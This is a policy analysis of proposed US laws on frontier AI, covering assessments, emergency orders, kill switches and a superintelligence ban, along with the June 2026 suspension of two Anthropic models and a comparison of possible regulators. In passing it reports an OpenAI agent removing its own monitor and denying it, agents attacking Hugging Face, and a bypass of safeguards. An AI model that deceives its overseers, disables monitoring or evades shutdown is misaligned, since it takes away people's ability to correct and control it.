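That is a real pass mark, but it is hard to apply and ignores the value of waiting. In the worked example, releasing the model at once would bring benefits of 20 and an expected loss of 12, so the model would pass. But society would do slightly better if the developer delayed release to run a perfect test. The bill compares releasing the model with never releasing it, but it may be more useful to compare releasing it now with releasing it later.

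A developer that fails the assessment can still release its model. It has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommended corrections, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or hiding the results, but it sets no fine for leaving a weakness in place. The secretary can intervene only once the risk is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and welcomed the bill, asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

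The incident reporting requirements are stronger than California's, because a loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days after it noticed suspicious activity, so a 72-hour deadline would hardly have made it disclose sooner. The deadline would matter more for a company that hoped to keep an incident quiet.

A flaw in the coverage threshold is that officials could raise the limits on computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The text on Trahan's website also misprints the computing threshold as "10✖26" operations, which is literally 260. The sponsors' summary gives the intended figure, 10^26.

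### Emergency orders

An emergency order could restrict a model's development, internal use or release, so it could cover a research model like the one behind the July attack. The commerce secretary would first issue a provisional order. Before doing so, the secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

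A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep restricting the model after that, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison.

At the hearing, the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. That reverses the rule for telephone charges, where the carrier has to prove that a suspended charge is reasonable. But the secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified, perhaps through a hearing officer. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a company could lose six weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic's own draft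 bill would involve a judge before an order took effect.

How broadly the clause applies depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself need not be. On a literal reading, a model that could help someone make a pathogen at some unknown date already poses a present risk. A cautious secretary would probably want signs that harm was close, but a bolder one could use the clause much as a regulator uses a power to refuse approval. A court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and would surely have to decide which reading is right.

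The power would also be exclusive, so neither the president nor any agency could restrict a frontier model in another way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, though officials could still impose such controls for a different stated reason.

The secretary's orders do little about open-weight models because they bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded a copy. The secretary could issue orders as soon as the bill became law, but very large developers would not need an outside assessor until a year after the government had licensed the first one. For perhaps 18 months, the secretary would have to judge imminent danger without the reports meant to reveal it.

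### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would apply to any company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut down the whole system.

The bill sets its computing threshold in dollars, so as prices fall, a developer can train a larger model without coming under the law. At the earlier example's price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it pays for twice as many. The dollar threshold keeps small companies exempt, but the same model is no safer when chips are cheaper.

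The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step only after finding that an incident had occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm: interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The fourth is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The secretary could therefore act well before a catastrophe, for example if an agent removed its own monitor. The definition may be too broad, since it could cover software that alters a safety setting without permission. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate.

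The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a gap in the bill, which counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, however, began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so this version was probably not written with that case in mind. A small amendment could close the gap, for example by counting any test that affects computers outside the company.

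### A pause and then approval

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill covering AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify, fine-tune or release such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, according to The Standard.

Nobody can say how long that would take. The FRONTIER Act gives an existing department 180 days to write its main rules. A new department would also have to hire staff, competing for them with the companies it had just told to stop. A ban on modification, if read literally, might stop a developer from fixing a released model with further training.

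After the pause, a company would need permission both to develop and to deploy an advanced model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a system changed, disabled or disconnected from the internet. No other bill compared here imposes as many controls. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the 20-year maximum prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

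Other members of Congress want officials to review models before release without stopping development first, as the American AI Security Act would. An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would have the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes the review as mandatory, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna also plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until a set of federal safeguards is in place.

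### From 51 casualties to everyone

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The sponsors' summary of the bill gives the casualty threshold less precisely, as "50+ deaths or serious injuries". California and New York's amended law use the same numbers as the bill. New York's original text required 100 casualties.

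These disasters are large but not unusual. The NotPetya computer worm of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, ten times the threshold, and nobody thought it could cause human extinction. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, roughly 160 million times the 51 in the definition.

The American definitions also don't depend on whether the harm is permanent. A year-long blackout and a one-day accident can count equally if they injure the same number of people. EU law mentions irreversibility in one place, where it defines a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. The EU definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold and covers significant harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, including harm well short of a disaster.

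A low threshold is practical because officials can gather evidence about smaller disasters and survive to use it. But liability and insurance may manage much of the risk of a $1 billion cyberattack, and the argument for keeping future options open is weaker there because people can rebuild.

Extinction still falls within the FRONTIER Act's definition, as a case of more than 50 deaths, and could dominate the assessment. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model kills everyone at one in a million and values each life at $10 million, the usual American figure:

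8.2 billion × $10 million ÷ 1 million = $82 billion

The model would then pass only if its benefits exceeded $82 billion. If another assessor put the chance at one in a billion, the benefits would need to exceed only $82 million. The bill leaves the estimate to the assessor's professional judgment and whatever rules the government writes, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

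Sanders and Casar wrote the only one of these texts that aims at existential risk. According to The Standard, the House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. Their summary from early September used a looser definition that included systems that only match people across "a broad range" of tasks, which some would say current models already do.

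The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which extends it to present dangers. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, since the OpenAI agent that denied removing its own monitor, for example, seems to have deceived a human. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but because it defines precursors so broadly, officials would have to decide which existing models were exempt.

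### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump remains president and can veto the new Congress's bills. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. They would normally need four Republican senators just to end debate on a bill in the Senate.

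The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of the three bills, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, which the original bill would have pre-empted, but a week later she had not published a new text. Losing Obernolte could make the bill less likely to become law under a Republican president, even if it became easier to pass in Congress.

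Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November, which gives him a say in the agenda. As of 26 November, however, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass by the deadline, its Republican co-sponsor and limited scope give it some chance of passing later.

The superintelligence bill was also still in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, although employees of several AI companies had endorsed it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called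 for a "more measured approach".

State legislatures may act first. Lau and colleagues count six governorships that Democrats gained in November, and six more states where the party now controls both the legislature and the governor's office. Governors there can sign frontier safety laws without waiting for Trump, though Congress could override those laws with a federal one.

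## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, compared with a telecoms revocation

In June 2026, no statute gave American officials the power to take a dangerous AI model off the market, but the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in one evening. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. A few years earlier, the FCC had taken about 20 months to bar a Chinese state-owned telephone company from carrying American traffic, also citing national security.

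### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told White House officials and the treasury secretary. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

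Accounts of 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Digital Today, Politico also reported that officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before imposing controls and had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

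Herrera and Nolan also report the 90-minute deadline, but no named official confirms it in these accounts, and Anthropic does not mention it in its two public statements on the case. If the report is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the formal order. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had at most about a day's warning.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence. The restrictions applied "until further notice", and the letter did not explain why they were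 necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. David Sacks, who advises the administration, considered the weakness far more serious. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that the weakness made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out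 of line with the report's contents.

It was unclear what would end the suspension. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. That was a separate task from repairing the safeguard on Fable 5, and completing one would not complete the other. Because the letter gave no reasons, Anthropic had to learn in meetings which problem it was supposed to solve.

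In July, Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee. Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

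If the order was a mistake, it did serious harm. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", who were looking for flaws in their own systems before criminals found them.

### How the models came back

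On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. In the letter allowing this, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

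By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter is more than 99% effective at blocking the method Amazon reported, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate, though safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious gap.

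*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists conditions from a letter seen by Reuters, and the filter is not among them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes early access for government testers and computing power for their research. The company presents some of these as a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to tell how many the government demanded.

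The promises about future models go well beyond the weakness that led to the order. They may be good for safety, but Anthropic made them while two of its models were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which left it in a poor position to prolong a dispute.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

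Anthropic also may not have been exporting anything, since customers never receive a copy of a hosted model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

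Commerce could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a stretch. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible, partly because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology.

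Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 export-control statute exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A challenger can mostly argue only that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and litigating those claims can easily take longer than 18 days.

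### China Telecom's twenty months

China Telecom (Americas) is a Delaware company ultimately owned by the Chinese state. It leased lines from other carriers and sold mobile service and private international connections. The FCC authorised its international service in 2001 and 2002. From 2007, the authorisations depended on five promises the company made to American security agencies, including one to protect customer records.

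In April 2020 a group of federal departments recommended that the FCC end those authorisations. On 24 April FCC staff issued a show-cause order, which gave the company 30 days to explain why the FCC should not start revocation proceedings. The company answered on 8 June. The FCC opened the proceedings that December and took more than 150 public comments. The company filed a 63-page final reply in March 2021.

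The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), published on 2 November, gave the company 60 days to stop providing service. The FCC (2021) confirmed the deadline as 3 January 2022 in a letter to the company's lawyer. The order found that the Chinese government could use the company to intercept, disrupt or misroute American communications. It also found that the company had broken two of its five promises and had not been candid with officials.

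The FCC had to show only that its case was more likely right than wrong, and it said the unclassified evidence was enough, though it also had classified evidence. It held that it could revoke an authorisation without any misconduct by the company, for reasons outside the company's control, such as a change in the security situation. The company wanted a live hearing before an administrative law judge, but the FCC decided the case on written submissions.

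A federal appeals court dismissed the company's first challenge in May 2021 because the FCC had not yet made a final decision. After the revocation, another appeals court refused to suspend the order. That court upheld the order in December 2022, ruling that the written procedure had been sufficient.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China Telecom (Americas) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law, through a private letter | Communications Act of 1934 |
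| Notice | Hours, or about a day at most | 30 days to answer the first order, and 60 days to stop after the last |
| Published reasons | None in the order; officials gave some later | A detailed public order |
| Evidence | Verbal, according to Anthropic, with no public findings | A public record, plus classified material |
| Chance to reply | Calls before the order and meetings after it | Written replies in June 2020 and March 2021 |
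| Time taken | About four hours from the reported 1 p.m. call to the order; 18 days until the controls ended | 18 months from the show-cause order to revocation; 20 months until service had to stop |
| Appeal | A licence application to the same department, and limited court review | Full review by a federal appeals court |
| Conditions for reinstatement | None stated at first; later, promises to cooperate and report | None, because the FCC found that no further safeguards would be enough |

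A permanent revocation ends a business, so it is more serious for the company than an 18-day suspension and calls for more procedure. The FCC was also judging a company's owner, who was not going to change, whereas Commerce was judging a product that its maker could alter within days.

### What speed and procedure each protect

China Telecom could keep carrying traffic for the whole 20 months. If the FCC was right about espionage, American communications were exposed all that time. Such a delay with a frontier model could defeat the purpose of acting. Once somebody posts a way around a model's safeguards, every user can try it within hours, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took only three days.

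Procedure protects against favouritism as well as mistakes, and favouritism was a real worry in June. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The order may still have been entirely about safety, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. But the letter gave no reasons, so outsiders could not check whether safety was the motive.

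Four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions on 18 June. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the order and been given a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restrictions, and who would decide. China Telecom had been able to read and answer the unclassified case against it before the FCC acted.

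Suppose one in ten urgent warnings about a released model is right. A dangerous model does harm worth 50 a day while it is available, and suspending a safe model costs its users 1 a day. A review takes 30 days and always reaches the right answer. The average loss per warning is:

Review first and then act: 0.1 × 30 × 50 = 150

Suspend at once and review within 30 days: 0.9 × 30 × 1 = 27

Suspend at once with no review for 300 days: 0.9 × 300 × 1 = 270

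Suspending first is much better here, but only if a prompt review follows. If the harm were only 5 a day, reviewing first would be better, with a loss of 15. The break-even point is a harm of 9 a day. That figure rises if companies learn that they can get a rival's product taken offline by phoning the White House, because more of the warnings will then be false. If only one warning in 50 is right, the harm has to exceed 49 a day to justify suspending first.

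### A provisional order with a short life

American courts already have a tool of this kind. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the court must hold a fuller hearing as soon as it can.

A law on frontier models could let an official suspend a model at once, as long as the developer received written reasons and a list of required fixes with the order. The order would lapse after 14 days unless the official persuaded a judge to approve it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private and ask government testers to settle disputed facts, such as whether other models could do the same thing. Without a judge's approval, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June. Anthropic and CAISI finished their tests within 18 days, so a 14-day deadline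 would be tight but not unreasonable.

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days with almost no court review, so the whole June suspension could have begun and ended before a judge considered it. A short time limit on such orders needs a rule against reissuing the same order without new facts. Even with both, judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and a company that is losing customers may accept the government's terms before the hearing.

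Anthropic's statement of 12 June said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. After the models returned, the company asked for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Kessler was less keen on new rules. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the June executive order, which suggests that they are under some pressure to comply with the order's voluntary scheme.

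Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge to rule before a model is suspended, so the model would stay available until the ruling. If a way around the model's safeguards were already spreading, it would be safer to let the official suspend it first and accept that some developers will wrongly lose a few days of business.

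## Choosing the body that holds the power

To replace improvised export controls with a power designed for dangerous models, Congress would have to decide who writes the rules, who reads the test results and who can order a model off the market. It could set up an independent commission like the FCC, add an office to a government department, or give the job to a security agency. It could also license private verifiers to do the checking and have officials supervise them.

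| | Independent commission | Office in a department | Security agency | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Grows over decades, but a new one starts from nothing | Can start with the department's existing testers | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons, weaker on other risks | Can pay what the industry pays |
| Independence | Once good, now weak in the United States | Low, since a minister can overrule it | Low, and it may want dangerous models for its own work | Free of ministers, but the developer pays the bill |
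| Speed | Slow, because members must agree and often consult the public | Fast if the minister wants it | Fast | Fast at testing, but cannot order anything |
| Access to secrets | Sees company secrets, and classified ones by arrangement | Sees both, with help from other departments | Best access to classified facts | Sees company secrets, and classified ones only with clearance |
| Accountability | Public votes, written reasons and court review | A minister answers to the legislature | Mostly behind closed doors | Only as good as the office that licenses them |

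A security agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) has the best claim to judging how much a new model would add to foreign states' ability to carry out attacks, because it knows which attacks they can already carry out. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and it might prefer to exploit the flaws a model finds before anyone repairs them. Its findings would mostly stay secret, so outsiders would have as little information as they had about the unexplained order of June.

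Britain has given the job of testing models to a body that cannot block their release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry, works with the security services and tests models by agreement with developers. Developers probably cooperate more readily because AISI lacks the power to block a release, but if a test goes badly, it can only try to persuade them.

### What made the FCC independent

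The Communications Act gives the FCC some distance from the president. Five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, the Senate must confirm each one, and no more than three may belong to one party. They vote on major decisions and publish their reasons, often with a dissent, and a court can overturn the result. The president picks the chair but, as the law used to be understood, could not fire a commissioner over a policy disagreement.

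The Act, which Congress passed in 1934, doesn't contain that last protection. In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and lawyers came to assume that FCC commissioners had it too.

The FCC's independence had already weakened before the Court returned to the question. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review and to follow his administration's reading of the law. In December the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally an independent agency, and the agency removed the word "independent" from its website during the hearing.

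In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president could fire FTC commissioners without cause. The FTC's statute had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The Court kept only one observation from its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*, that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the president's power of removal.

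The FCC issues licences, writes rules and fines companies, so it can hardly claim that exception, and neither could an AI commission with the power to stop a release. The Court indicated in 2025 that it regards the Federal Reserve as a special case, but it based that on the history of central banking, which wouldn't help an AI regulator.

Chief Justice Roberts defended the result by arguing that such officials use the president's power and must therefore answer to him, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The argument has some force for AI, because voters can punish a president who allows a dangerous model to be released but cannot vote out a commissioner. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution's text and long practice allow Congress to limit the grounds for removal.

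A limit on how many commissioners can belong to one party does little if the president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. On 1 July, two days after the ruling, the FTC, which has five seats, voted 2–0 on a proposal about state AI laws.

The president's power to dismiss commissioners weakens the American case for a commission rather than an office in a department. The worry in June was that officials might favour one developer over another, and commissioners who can lose their posts offer much less protection against that. Congress can still require written reasons, deadlines and a judge's approval, which bind whoever holds the post. European law still protects the heads of national telecoms regulators from dismissal over policy, although the EU put its own AI Office inside the European Commission.

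### When the statute leaves the main question open

The FCC's independence also did not produce a steady policy on net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow particular websites or charge them for priority. The problem began with two definitions in the 1996 Act. A "telecommunications service" carries the customer's information between points the customer chooses without changing it, while an "information service" offers a way to store, process or retrieve information. The Act treats providers of the first as common carriers, but not providers of the second. Broadband carries data unchanged but also comes with functions such as looking up website addresses, and Congress did not specify which definition applied to it.

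| Year | How the FCC classified broadband | FCC vote | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | 3–2 | Upheld the order in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | 3–2 | Mostly upheld the order in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | 3–2 | Suspended the order, then struck it down in January 2025 |

Each vote followed party lines. In 2016 and 2019, the same appeals court upheld opposite readings of the same words under *Chevron* deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 case. Judges had to accept the responsible agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, and the court found both readings reasonable.

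The 2024 order also came late. President Biden took office in January 2021, but the FCC had no Democratic majority until September 2023. His nominee for the open seat, Gigi Sohn, withdrew after more than a year without a Senate vote, and the commission remained split 2–2. An AI commission could deadlock the same way while developers released several generations of models.

Soon after the new majority acted, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may consider an agency's view but need not accept it. A federal appeals court then read the 1996 definitions for itself and decided that broadband is an information service. Unless Congress or the Supreme Court steps in, a future FCC will find it very hard to reverse that classification.

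*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency express power to define a term, and the FRONTIER Act does this for some of its terms. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, officials would write the criteria for when a modification to a model is "substantial" and so triggers a new transparency report, and would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Judges would probably respect those choices within wide limits.

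The bill contains no such instruction for "imminent catastrophic risk", the trigger for an emergency order. Officials could try to define the phrase under their general rulemaking power, but a judge would make the final decision on its meaning. That would keep a new administration from quietly widening or narrowing the power. It would also leave a technical question to a court without technical staff, possibly after the government had already used the power against a company. Congress could avoid this by saying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

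### The attempt to use the FCC for AI

The Trump administration has tried to give the FCC a role in AI without a new statute. In an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of wireline networks, the FCC asked whether it should eventually examine state AI laws too. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, then directed the agency to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules. The FCC was to begin this proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department listed the state laws it objected to.

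The inquiry relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC override state and local rules that in effect stop a company from offering telecommunications service. A city that takes years to approve a trench for cable can stop a company this way, but a state rule that makes an AI developer report an escaped model does not obviously have that effect.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia made this objection in a letter of 18 December 2025. They wrote that the FCC could claim such a power only if "it was prepared to regulate the entire economy", including self-driving cars and the practice of law. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that two of the signatories were Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah. INCOMPAS, a trade association, defended the inquiry as targeted because it did not cover AI models in general. It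 wanted the FCC to consider state limits on the use of AI in managing networks, preventing fraud or automating permits. The FCC has a better argument for overriding those limits, since they might affect telephone service, but that argument would not help it override a law like SB 53.

The net neutrality cases make the broader claim even harder to defend. When the FCC gave up its common-carrier power over broadband in 2017, it also tried to bar states from writing their own net neutrality rules. The appeals court struck down that blanket ban in 2019, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate an area generally cannot stop states from regulating it. An AI model is much more like an information service than a telephone line, so the FCC would face the same problem.

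The idea seems to have gone little further. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement. The list contains no FCC rule.

Congress could extend the FCC's powers. The FCC has long experience of licensing and supervising private certifiers, but little practice in judging whether software might help someone make a pathogen.

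### An office created in one line

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, license the verifiers and advise the commerce secretary on emergency orders. But the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. No section sets up the office, authorises money for it or lets it pay experts more than the normal government scale. The office could charge fees to cover registration costs, but the bill gives it few other ways to raise money.

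The June draft that led to the bill would have put the department's existing testing centre, CAISI, in charge. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July bill does not mention CAISI.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main work |
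|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | About $390 million (2024), covered by fees on the industry | Roughly 1,400 | Rules, licences and enforcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million, or nearly $90 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff | Testing and research |
| CAISI | $15 million | Probably a few dozen | Voluntary testing and standards |
| CAISI under the June draft | $100 million | Not specified | Testing, and licensing of verifiers |
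| Under Secretary's office in the FRONTIER Act | None authorised | Not specified | Rules, reports, and licensing of verifiers |

An AI regulator overseeing a handful of companies would need far fewer staff than the FCC. The British figure is a better guide, though AISI doesn't have to write or enforce rules. If each technical employee costs $400,000 a year, including office space and support, a staff of 100 would cost $40 million, almost three times CAISI's appropriation, before computing costs. CAISI also lost two prominent people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, in mid-2026.

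Fees could pay for the new office, as they do for the FCC. If five very large developers split a bill of $100 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million. A company enters the very large developer tier only after spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so the fee would add at most 0.6% to its AI spending. Congress could also fund the office through an ordinary spending bill, even without an authorisation, but the FRONTIER Act does not ensure that it will.

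The deadlines are tight even for a well-funded office. It would have 180 days to finish rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modifications, including time for public comment. Congress gave the FCC about as long in 1996 to write its network-sharing rules. The FCC already had a large staff and six decades of experience, whereas the Under Secretary would first have to find office space and hire staff. The FCC met its deadline but then spent years defending the rules in court.

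The commerce secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. This would fill the post sooner, but nobody would have to question the candidate in public about ties to developers or how they would judge an imminent risk. Senate confirmation wouldn't make the office independent, because after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss a confirmed official just as easily, but it would give senators one chance to reject a bad choice.

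The amended text of a second bill, H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the same department within 60 days. The secretary would act through a different official, the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. If both bills passed as written, one under secretary might run the government's testers while another wrote the rules that depended on their results.

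### Private verifiers with a public licence

Private verifiers might make up for part of the staff shortage because they can pay more than the normal federal pay scale allows. That scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn.

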